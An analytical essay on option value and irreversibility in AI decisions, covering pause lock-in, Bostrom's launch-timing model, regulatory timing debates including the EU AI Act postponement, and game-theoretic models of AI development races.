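A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps the weights private can withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, and the company loses the option to withdraw the model. Even a strict halt on new training would not restore that option. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, but developers have already published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times as many. Any damage that people do with the copies is an irrecoverable loss in addition to the lost option.

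Dependence on AI closes options gradually. A hospital that stops training people to read scans can return to human readers only after spending years training new ones. For an army that relies on AI, going back may cost more than its government will pay. Both cases resemble the paved farmland that a planner could restore at a price.

Loss of human control would close more options than any other outcome in the debate, because people would lose the power to correct the mistake. If it led to human extinction, the lives of everyone alive would also be permanently lost.

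If AI is delayed, the deaths that earlier advances would have prevented cannot be undone. As in Sunstein's air-pollution example, these deaths count in full against waiting, with no extra premium. Their number depends on what the pause covers. Ralston argues that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can save lives without superintelligence. A pause that allowed such systems would lead to fewer of these deaths than one that stopped all AI.

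If people cannot lift a restriction on AI after the reason for it has gone, they lose the option to deploy. Bostrom fears that a pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

A lost lead is harder to classify. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says a developer that is well ahead can "burn" its lead by slowing down to work on safety without falling behind. If it uses up the lead on an early pause, it cannot do this later, when the systems may be more dangerous. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead to take costly precautions. The leader therefore loses the option to slow down later, and it cannot recover the profits it gives up.

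| Effect | Irrecoverable loss | Closed option |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Damage from the copies | Withdrawing the model |
| Dependence on AI | The cost of disruption | Going back cheaply |
| Loss of human control | Possibly everyone's life | Nearly every later choice |
| Deaths during a delay | Yes | None |
| Restrictions that outlast their reason | The benefits people miss | Deploying AI |
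| A lost lead | The leader's profits and influence | Slowing down later without falling behind |

Only the items in the last column affect option value. Those in the middle column count in the calculation as ordinary losses, however large or permanent.

### How heavily the deaths weigh

Bostrom calculates how long people should wait if they care only about the length of their own lives. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch that has a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

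(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This is another now-or-never comparison, and Bostrom goes on to let people choose the date. People die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk of extinction at a continuous rate r. People should then wait until the risk has fallen to

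(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

At that level, another year of research would save about as many lives, on average, as would be lost to the delay. The table gives the best delay in years, calculated from Bostrom's formula.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
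| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime if research is slow, while a short wait is enough if research is fast. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and falls slowly. When research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, people should launch once the chance of extinction is about 19 per cent.

The delays are this short partly because the model's death rate is too high in the early years. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day are about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. A constant rate of 1/40 means 2.5 per cent die each year, more than three times as many. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the formula implies.

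With the actual death rate, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 or 7 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait is ten or eleven years, compared with eight months before the correction.

Bostrom also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. In this version, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, and a system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. If a test took place before safety work had changed those values, a pass would lower the average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent, and a failure would raise it to about 80. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

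Bostrom suggests developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can make the fastest progress on safety once they have the system to study. In all of his calculations, people die while deployment is delayed, but waiting never removes the option to deploy. He discusses the danger that waiting could remove that option, but he doesn't put a number on it.

### An example with lock-in

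An invented example can include both. Suppose that deploying an AI system is worth +100 with a probability of 0.8 and −200 with a probability of 0.2, and that nobody can reverse it. Deploying now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

If the government waits one period and learns the truth, it will deploy the system only if it is safe. With a discount factor β of 0.9, waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72.

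Let ℓ be the lock-in probability, the chance that the government cannot end the delay. If society gets nothing from AI in that case, waiting is worth 72(1 − ℓ), which is more than 40 as long as ℓ is below 0.44. The asymmetry argument therefore holds even if the government might be unable to end the pause, provided the chance that it can is above 56 per cent.

Full learning is an optimistic assumption, so let s be the chance that the government learns the truth during the delay. If it learns nothing, it deploys the system one period late, which is worth 36. Without lock-in, waiting is worth 36 + 36s, so it is better than deploying now if s is above 0.11. With a lock-in probability of 20 per cent, waiting is worth four-fifths as much, so s has to be above 0.39 for waiting to be better.

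Deployment may also be partly reversible. If people can undo a share φ of the harm, deploying now is worth 40 + 40φ. With full learning and no lock-in, waiting is better only if φ is below 0.8. With 20 per cent lock-in, that threshold falls to 0.44. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore have a better case for early deployment than one that publishes them, even if their models are equally risky.

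| Condition for waiting to be better | No lock-in | 20 per cent lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning the truth, if nobody can undo the harm | Above 0.11 | Above 0.39 |
| Share of the harm that people can undo, with full learning | Below 0.80 | Below 0.44 |

A 20 per cent probability of lock-in removes a fifth of whatever waiting is worth, but the loss from deaths during the delay is the same however little the government learns. Suppose that the delay carries no risk of lock-in but causes deaths valued at 14.4, beyond any loss already included in β. With full learning, these deaths have the same effect as the lock-in risk, because 14.4 is a fifth of the full 72. With less learning, the deaths reduce the value of waiting by more than the lock-in risk would, and s has to be above 0.51 instead of 0.39.

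Even a temporary pause can last too long. If the government learns the truth after one period but cannot deploy a safe system until the sixth, waiting is worth about 43. If it cannot deploy until the seventh, waiting is worth about 38, and the government would do better to deploy the system at the start.

In the example, lock-in does harm only if the system proves safe, because nobody would want to deploy a dangerous one. The relevant lock-in probability is therefore the chance that people could not end the pause even after learning that AI was safe. This may be much lower than the chance that the pause becomes permanent for any reason.

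### How likely is lock-in?

Grace's argument is strongest for this narrower probability, because clear evidence that AI was safe and valuable would give people a strong reason to resume. But the evidence may be less clear than that, and the people who decide may not be the ones who lose most by waiting.

Bostrom describes two ways a pause could continue past its planned end. Each time the planned date arrives, people may prefer to put off a frightening step a little longer. Power may also remain with people who are neither very old nor very sick and can wait for decades, and by then others in the same position may have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but worries more about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

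*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. The first group includes the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The second includes many countries' bans on human cloning, which have lasted for decades. These few selected cases are not enough to estimate how likely an AI pause is to become indefinite. The cloning bans may also have lasted because most people still support them, in which case they are not examples of bans that outlasted their justification.

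The design of a pause affects how easily it can end. If one company pauses alone, competitors eventually catch up and the pause loses its purpose. A strictly enforced worldwide ban does not end this way, because AI development cannot continue anywhere else. The strict enforcement that makes a ban effective therefore also raises the probability of lock-in.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a company moves its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if others do not follow. This lowers the lock-in probability, since the pause has a condition for ending and the company keeps the people it would need to restart. However, the company may resume training before anyone has learned much.

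Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, recommends "building the brakes", or preparing to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that this is necessary, without yet committing anyone to a pause. He accepts that the brakes could do harm, above all because an international system for restraining AI might concentrate power. A surveillance system that nobody could dismantle would also close off an option, even if AI development resumed.

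Conditions may also be worse when a pause ends than when it began. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban on training, AI could advance abruptly once the ban ends. People would then have lost the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. He adds that pausing too early may seem pointless afterwards and leave people less willing to pause when it would help.

### When people disagree about the probabilities

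The example assumes a 20 per cent chance of harm. For any other chance μ, deploying now is worth 100 − 300μ, and waiting with full learning is worth 90(1 − μ) before accounting for lock-in. The table shows how much lock-in there can be before waiting is no longer the better choice.

| Chance of harm | Waiting is better if lock-in probability is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 44% |
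| 25% | 63% |
| 34% or more | 100% |

Published estimates cover this whole range. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. They also quote estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20 per cent) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10 to 25 per cent). In a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at roughly 40 per cent. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

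These people are not all estimating the same event, and the payoffs in the example are invented. But across Amodei's range alone, the tolerable lock-in probability would go from 14 to 63 per cent. Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about everything else, including how hard a pause would be to end.

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent and warns that the answers may come too late. If more research is unlikely to settle the disagreement in time, s is low, which weakens the argument for waiting to learn. Deploying now is still unattractive, because at a 50 per cent chance of harm it is worth −50 in the example.

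Delay can help even if it reveals nothing, because researchers may use the time to make the system safer. If they cut the chance of harm from 20 to 10 per cent, waiting without learning anything is worth 63, compared with 40 for deploying now. Bostrom separates the benefit of learning about the system from the benefit of making it safer in his testing model. Anyone arguing for a pause should do the same, because someone who doubts that tests will reveal much may still believe that safety research works.

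### Harms that outweigh everything else

If the harm in the example is 400 instead of 200, deploying now is worth nothing, and waiting is better at any lock-in probability below 100%. If the harm is 100,000, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of it is enough to produce the same result. At that scale, the decision depends almost entirely on how bad the analyst thinks extinction would be, and estimates of learning or lock-in hardly matter.

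In 2003, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people might live in the future. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) recalls Bostrom's later claim that even reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

Such stakes do not automatically favour a pause, because never having AI might also destroy most of that future. Multiplying both the gain and the harm in the example by a million leaves every threshold unchanged. The harm dominates only if a catastrophe would be far worse than a permanent ban. Someone who thinks humanity can flourish without superintelligence will believe that it would be, but someone who thinks humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence may not.

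### Whose losses count

Bostrom's 2026 calculations cover only people alive today. Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations and what most living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse a perspective that counts only people alive today, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

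Even people who care only about their own survival have different interests. Suppose that research cuts the risk of extinction by 10 per cent a year. Under Bostrom's condition, a sick person with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year benefits from another year's delay only if that risk is above about 48 per cent. For a healthy young adult with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, the threshold is about 0.3 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

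Counting future generations, by contrast, makes the deaths during a short delay a smaller part of the total and makes the losses from extinction and from a permanent ban much larger. This strengthens the case for a delay that people can reliably end, and it makes the probability of lock-in more important in judging any other delay.

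## Option-value arguments about adopting AI rules now or later

A government that postpones rules on AI keeps its own choice open, but companies go on deploying AI in the meantime and may be unable to withdraw some of what they deploy. Policy writers therefore use option-value reasoning to support opposite advice, depending on whether they think the law or the harm from AI is harder to undo.

### When the law is the irreversible act

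*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that regulators hold a real option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they see which problems arise. Rinehart is responding to a claim legislators often hear, that technology is outrunning the law and they must catch up. Existing law applies while regulators wait. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI in the United States, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination cases.

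The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes a fuller case in comments to the White House's science office, arguing that agencies should apply general laws and gather evidence before they impose "irreversible regulatory costs". It cites American telecommunications rules of the 1980s and 1990s, which the policy analyst Adam Thierer blames for delaying digital networks and mobile phones.

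Many of these costs may be reversible. ICLE cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. Much of that is the yearly expense of running separate compliance systems, which companies could stop paying if the states repealed the laws. In Pindyck's two-period model, waiting lost its advantage once the government could recover about 75 per cent of the policy's cost. The political argument for treating a law as irreversible is stronger, since legislators may never repeal a bad one.

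Rinehart also mistakenly counts the flexibility as part of a new regulation's value. It is part of the value of waiting, because a government gives it up when it passes a law it can hardly repeal. He does acknowledge that the regulator's flexibility creates uncertainty for companies, which may prefer a clear law to years of lawsuits.

One objection to waiting is that some harm may be permanent by the time anyone legislates. Rinehart replies that regulators already have strong tools, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But a recall, for example, works only if the maker can take the product back, and a developer can't take back a model after publishing its weights. Detection also helps only if someone can still stop the harm.

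### When the harm is the irreversible act

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the possibility of "near-existential" harm and advise governments to err on the side of caution. They too use real options, treating a regulation as an investment that the government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They say the government should monitor how its rules work and reconsider them when the evidence changes.

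Precaution and flexibility can conflict here, because the option to delay a rule is the one Rinehart wants to keep. Gibson and Tang's advice makes sense if governments can revise rules more easily than they can repair the harm. A sceptic will answer that governments rarely revise rules. Gibson and Tang reply that governments must monitor the rules and be willing to reopen them, but a willing government may still lack the votes or the time.

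They also discuss breakeven analysis, which helps when nobody can estimate the risk. The analyst asks how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. A rule that costs $1 billion, for example, breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points. This is still a now-or-never test, which leaves out the option to wait.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) sets out when each principle would be right. The best policy depends on the ratio of the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the technology if this ratio is low, allow it if the ratio is high, and wait and monitor if it is in between. Kaivanto recommends trials of limited length and size because they bring the ratio into this middle range while regulators and companies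 learn more about it. However, disagreements about AI rules are mostly about the ratio, which the model cannot determine.

### When the ability to regulate takes years to build

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept part of both arguments. They think governments predict technology badly and rules are harder to change than people expect, so they oppose heavy regulation for now. But they also think governments cannot simply wait, because hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting workable legal powers takes years. A government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond in a measured way.

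Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build the capacity to regulate without yet using most of it. Companies would report on their most advanced models, employees could disclose dangers without losing their jobs, and public institutes would test the models. They also want companies to guard their model weights better, since a government cannot control how a system is used once a foreign power has stolen it.

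The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock say that one rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the arrival of transformative AI would justify it. A programme with a 5 per cent chance of success breaks even only if success is worth twenty times the programme's cost. Success may well be worth that much here, but this argument doesn't help governments choose between programmes that compete for the same few experts.

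Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, responds to the libertarian objection that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. He concedes that officials might abuse these powers, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public ever demands rules in a hurry. The longer essay adds that elected politicians should supervise the agencies and that most of the proposed measures only gather information. It omits wider emergency powers from its proposals because of the danger of abuse.

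In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. Winter and Bullock also oppose such a ban, a form of waiting that others recommend. They argue that it would be hard to reverse, because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023), and that it would remove the states' options before any federal rule existed. ICLE, by contrast, wants Congress to override state laws on the design and training of AI models, but would leave general laws such as consumer protection in place. Its policy of waiting therefore includes a commitment that may itself be hard to undo.

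| | Rinehart | Gibson and Tang | Winter and Bullock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to preserve | Passing a better law later | Revising or dropping a rule | Regulating competently if it becomes necessary |
| Cost of keeping it | Harm during the wait, and uncertainty for companies | Benefits lost to caution, and monitoring | Public money, and some risk of abuse |
| What the government hopes to learn | Which problems arise in practice | Whether the rules work, and how AI develops | What advanced models can do |
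| What would end the option | Harm that nobody can repair | Rules that become politically fixed | Starting too late, or stolen weights |

### The arguments in one example

An invented example can illustrate all of these positions. Suppose that a rule on AI costs companies 60 whenever the government introduces it. Introducing it today prevents lasting harm with an expected value of 10 before next year. AI has an even chance of proving dangerous. If it does, the rule will prevent harm worth 100 from next year on. Otherwise, it will prevent no further harm.

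Without discounting, a rule today is worth 10 + 50 − 60 = 0. A government that waits to learn whether AI is dangerous, and introduces the rule only if it is, gains ½ × (100 − 60) = 20. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Rule now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0 | 20 |
| Companies recover 80 per cent of the cost after a repeal | 24 | 20 |
| A rule today prevents lasting harm of 35 instead of 10 | 25 | 20 |

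Rinehart's advice to wait is right only in the base case. It is wrong in the other two cases because recoverable costs and lasting damage both favour adopting AI rules early, as they favour early adoption in Pindyck's model.

The example so far assumes that the government always learns the truth and acts on it. Suppose instead that it has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so in time, and that companies can recover half their costs after a repeal. A rule today is then worth 7.5 and waiting is worth 10. If the government builds enough capacity to raise that chance to 90 per cent, a rule today is worth 13.5 and waiting is worth 18.

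The capacity is therefore worth 6 to a government that regulates early and 8 to one that waits. A government needs the same knowledge to repeal a useless rule as to introduce a necessary one. This supports Winter and Bullock's claim that people who want stricter rules should back their measures too. In this example, no government should spend more than 8 on the capacity.

### Knowing when to act

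A commenter on Bullock's article liked the distinction between building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it, but thought the decision would be harder. Governments may not notice that the time to act has come. Winter and Bullock's own examples give reason to worry about this. In early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year.

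Their answer is to collect information early. The objection also counts against Rinehart, because a government that relies on detection needs companies to tell it what they find. Some will do so only if a law requires it, and the law's wording determines what they must report. The EU obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on a single definition whose scope is unclear.

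Legislators can also decide in advance when to act by passing an if-then rule, which takes effect only when a stated event occurs. The event serves the same purpose as the damage threshold in Pindyck's continuous-time model. Because the rule is already law, officials don't have to win the political argument again during a crisis.

But a legislature cannot observe danger as easily as Pindyck's government observes damage, so it has to use a measurable proxy. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and they acknowledge that this gives unelected officials more power. The agency would still have to notice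 that its definition was out of date.

### Rules that are easier to undo

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. ICLE wants one in every future AI regulation, together with periodic reviews. The clause removes useless rules that legislators would never have got round to repealing, but it can also remove necessary ones if legislators are too slow to renew them.

In the example, suppose again that companies can recover half their costs and that the government acts in time only half the time. An ordinary rule is then worth 7.5. With a sunset clause, a useless rule always ends, but a necessary one lapses half the time. The value falls to −2.5 because losing a necessary rule costs 70, while keeping a useless one wastes only 30. The clause would help only if the government renewed a necessary rule at least 79 per cent of the time.

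A review date avoids this problem because the rule stays in force while legislators reconsider it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regulation with periodic reviews and updates as the default for new technologies. It also warns that companies may react to a rule by getting around it, so a review's findings may partly result from the rule itself.

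A licence that the regulator can withdraw makes approval more reversible, as long as the company still controls the system. Some licences also cover planned changes. ICLE describes American guidance that lets the maker of a medical device state beforehand how it plans to modify its AI and test the changes, so that it does not need a new approval each time.

There is little evidence on whether such clauses work, and most of it consists of single cases. ICLE's main example is a 2004 law in which Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft until a fixed date, unless a serious incident occurred first. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this policy with the growth of a thriving industry and says the FAA now has enough flight data to write good rules.

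The case is weaker than it looks. Congress moved the deadline from 2012 to 2023, so the original deadline did not force a decision. Reusable rockets, one of ICLE's examples of success, mostly carry satellites, so passenger-safety rules would not have affected most of their launches. The FAA also kept its power to protect the general public throughout. Like people on the ground during a launch, many of the people AI might harm have not agreed to the risk.

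### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. According to the National Law Review, the start date of these duties for stand-alone systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

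The EU was waiting mainly for its rules to become easier to comply with, rather than to find out whether the systems are dangerous. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, lawmakers explain that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Meanwhile, if a faulty system refuses someone a loan, later rules will not make good that person's loss.

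According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm MoFo, the European Commission first proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other aids were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that companies would not know when the rules applied. The final law sets fixed dates instead, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

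For stand-alone systems, the fixed date is the latest one the trigger would have allowed. The MoFo briefing reports that the full standards might not be ready before December 2026. If they had been ready then and the Commission had confirmed them at once, the duties would have begun around June 2027, six months earlier than they now will. Lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start in return for certainty about the date.

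It is doubtful that lawmakers gained much certainty, because they had just moved a fixed date. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, and those that had waited were better off. More companies may wait next time. Rules that a government can easily postpone therefore lose some of their effect before they apply.

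Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has only bought itself time. If she is right, the delay will be useful only if lawmakers reconsider the duties before December 2027. The amendment still weakens the claim that legislation is practically permanent, since it shows that the EU can revise a major AI law within two years, although doing so required a new law.

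The same amendment made the Act stricter elsewhere. It banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The Act requires a regular review of its list of banned practices, and this may have helped lawmakers add the bans, although they could have done so without it. By the time they acted, such systems were in widespread use, and the preamble mentions the lasting psychological harm that the images can do.

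## When rivals can act during the wait

In the real-options models of AI so far, a developer or government that waits can still make the same choice later. This may not be true if a rival can deploy first, because the rival's release can take most of the gain and expose everyone to the harm that waiting was meant to avoid. Economists use the term "preemption" for acting early to get ahead of a rival.

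The earlier lock-in example can include a rival. There, a system had an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 200, so deploying it at once was worth 40 and waiting to learn the truth was worth 72. Now suppose that a rival, who doesn't know the truth either, deploys during that period with probability p. The rival then takes the whole gain, but the developer who waited still suffers the loss if the system proves dangerous, which costs 40 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

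72(1 − p) − 40p = 72 − 112p.

| Chance that the rival deploys first | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 40 |
| 10% | 61 | 40 |
| 20% | 50 | 40 |
| 30% | 38 | 40 |
| 50% | 16 | 40 |

Deploying now is better once p exceeds 29 per cent. The threshold for the lock-in probability was higher, at 44 per cent, because a society that cannot end a pause at least avoids the harm.

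### Two developers with the same choice

The rival must also decide whether to deploy now or wait, and its choice depends on what it expects the first developer to do. Suppose the two developers are identical and each would lose 200 in a disaster. If they deploy at the same time, now or after waiting, each has an even chance of winning the whole gain. The table shows one developer's expected payoff, first with a loss of 200 and then with a loss of 250.

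| Choice | Loss 200, rival waits | Loss 200, rival deploys | Loss 250, rival waits | Loss 250, rival deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 40 | 0 | 30 | −10 |
| Wait | 36 | −40 | 36 | −50 |

With a loss of 200, deploying now is better for each developer whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both deploy and expect 0, although each could have had 36 if both had waited.

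With a loss of 250, a developer prefers to wait if it expects the rival to wait, but still deploys if it expects the rival to deploy. There are then two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both deploy. In either case, neither developer gains by changing course alone. Waiting is better only if the rival's chance of deploying is below 13 per cent, or below 47 per cent if the loss is 400.

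A larger loss therefore gives the developer more reason to hold back only when the rival might also hold back. If the rival is certain to deploy, the loss is equally likely whatever the developer does, so its size doesn't affect the developer's choice.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* builds a theory of the AI race on the case in which the rival deploys. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so takes everything. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss to each country in a disaster. The leader can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same for both, so a country would rather lead than follow whenever

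V > I/π,

however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because countries in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If π is 0.8, D is 200 and I is 10, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. For the two countries together, deployment is worthwhile only above 112.5. Doubling D widens the region without making either country more cautious. According to the paper, a limited AI accident would therefore do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules.

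This conclusion depends on the assumption that if one country waits, its rival will deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. The paper defends this as a description of a race already under way. But it also assumes that longer research makes AI safer, so if both countries waited, they would face less risk, and the disaster term would no longer cancel. Although the paper calls its model a real-options model, neither threshold depends on how uncertain V is or on what a country could learn by waiting.

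A country that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, which grows stronger as D increases. In the example, a country that thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and its rival's a 75 per cent chance, would rather lead than follow at any positive V.

The paper proposes two remedies. One is to make the leader liable for an extra 2D (400 here), which raises the point at which it deploys to 112.5. The liability must be this large because the leader's own loss has cancelled out; D would be enough if its rival would wait. In the equations, the leader pays only if the system proves unsafe, but in the text it forfeits collateral whenever it deploys without a safety certificate. That collateral would need to be only 80. The other remedy is to share the prize, of which the follower would need about 44 per cent in this example.

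### When developers can see each other stop

In other models, greater danger does slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms whose development work can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm decides when to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither develops its technology beyond a certain level. At that level even a firm with no active rival would stop, so the first firm to stop knows the other will follow. In one of their examples, doubling the initial risk lowers this limit from about 3.5 to 1.7 units of technology.

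The limit can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, a firm that stops loses ground and remains exposed to the risk from the rival's work. Racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium if detection is slow enough, or if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. But faster detection can also do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because it makes each firm more willing to keep racing until it can confirm that the other has stopped.

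Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop AI, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of that research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the yearly rate at which disaster strikes when firms race. Keeping pace with safety research can be an equilibrium if

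λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

and racing can be one if

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between the limits, firms' choices depend on what they expect each other to do, as in the two-developer example with a loss of 250. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

Firms can also build a lead by using a new model internally before rivals know about it. At moderate levels of risk, pacing therefore breaks down if the time between building a model and deploying it is too long. With the same numbers and a constant risk, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.75 roughly triples the longest delay at which pacing can hold. When λ is above 1, pacing can hold at any delay, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing ahead.

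Secrecy looks more useful in a model without rivals. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, considers one firm that can improve its product with cheap, reversible patches or with expensive "pivots", such as a new base model. Debt distorts the timing of pivots but not of patches. The firm also decides how often to publish test results, and it does best to announce short periods of silence around major changes, which Buhai suggests regulators allow. The model predicts that firms will publish less just before a major release. Buhai explains how to test this prediction but has not tested it. If rivals are watching, however, the same silence could hide the progress that they need to see in order to hold back.

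### Standards, delays, commitments and taxes

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares ways of slowing a race between two developers. It assumes that a model's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), that the harm from releasing it is the square of the gap between its quality and 1, and that the first developer to release gets 70 per cent of the market. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, a developer without rivals would release after 2.40 years, and the best time for society is 2.64 years. Fear of the rival brings the release forward to 0.38 years, when quality is only 32 per cent. By the same formula, a third developer would bring it forward to about 0.17 years.

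| Policy | Release date in years | Value to society, according to Qi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| Mandatory delay of 0.19 years | 0.38 | −1.14 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Voluntary commitments that developers cannot break | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.71 |

The values for no policy and for the delay assume that both developers release at 0.38 years. But under Qi's payoffs, the second developer would earn more by waiting until 2.40 years, which would raise the value with no policy from −0.59 to about 0.06.

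Under the mandatory delay, a developer must announce that its model is finished, stop improving it, and wait before releasing it. Qi argues that developers would announce 0.19 years earlier to keep the same release date, so the public would get a worse model. A minimum standard avoids this because no developer can release a poor model, whatever the date.

The algebra in Qi's appendix does not support this result. The delay reduces the value of leading and of following by the same proportion, so the best time to announce is still at 0.38 years. The developer then releases the same model 0.19 years later, which changes the model's value to society by only about 2 per cent.

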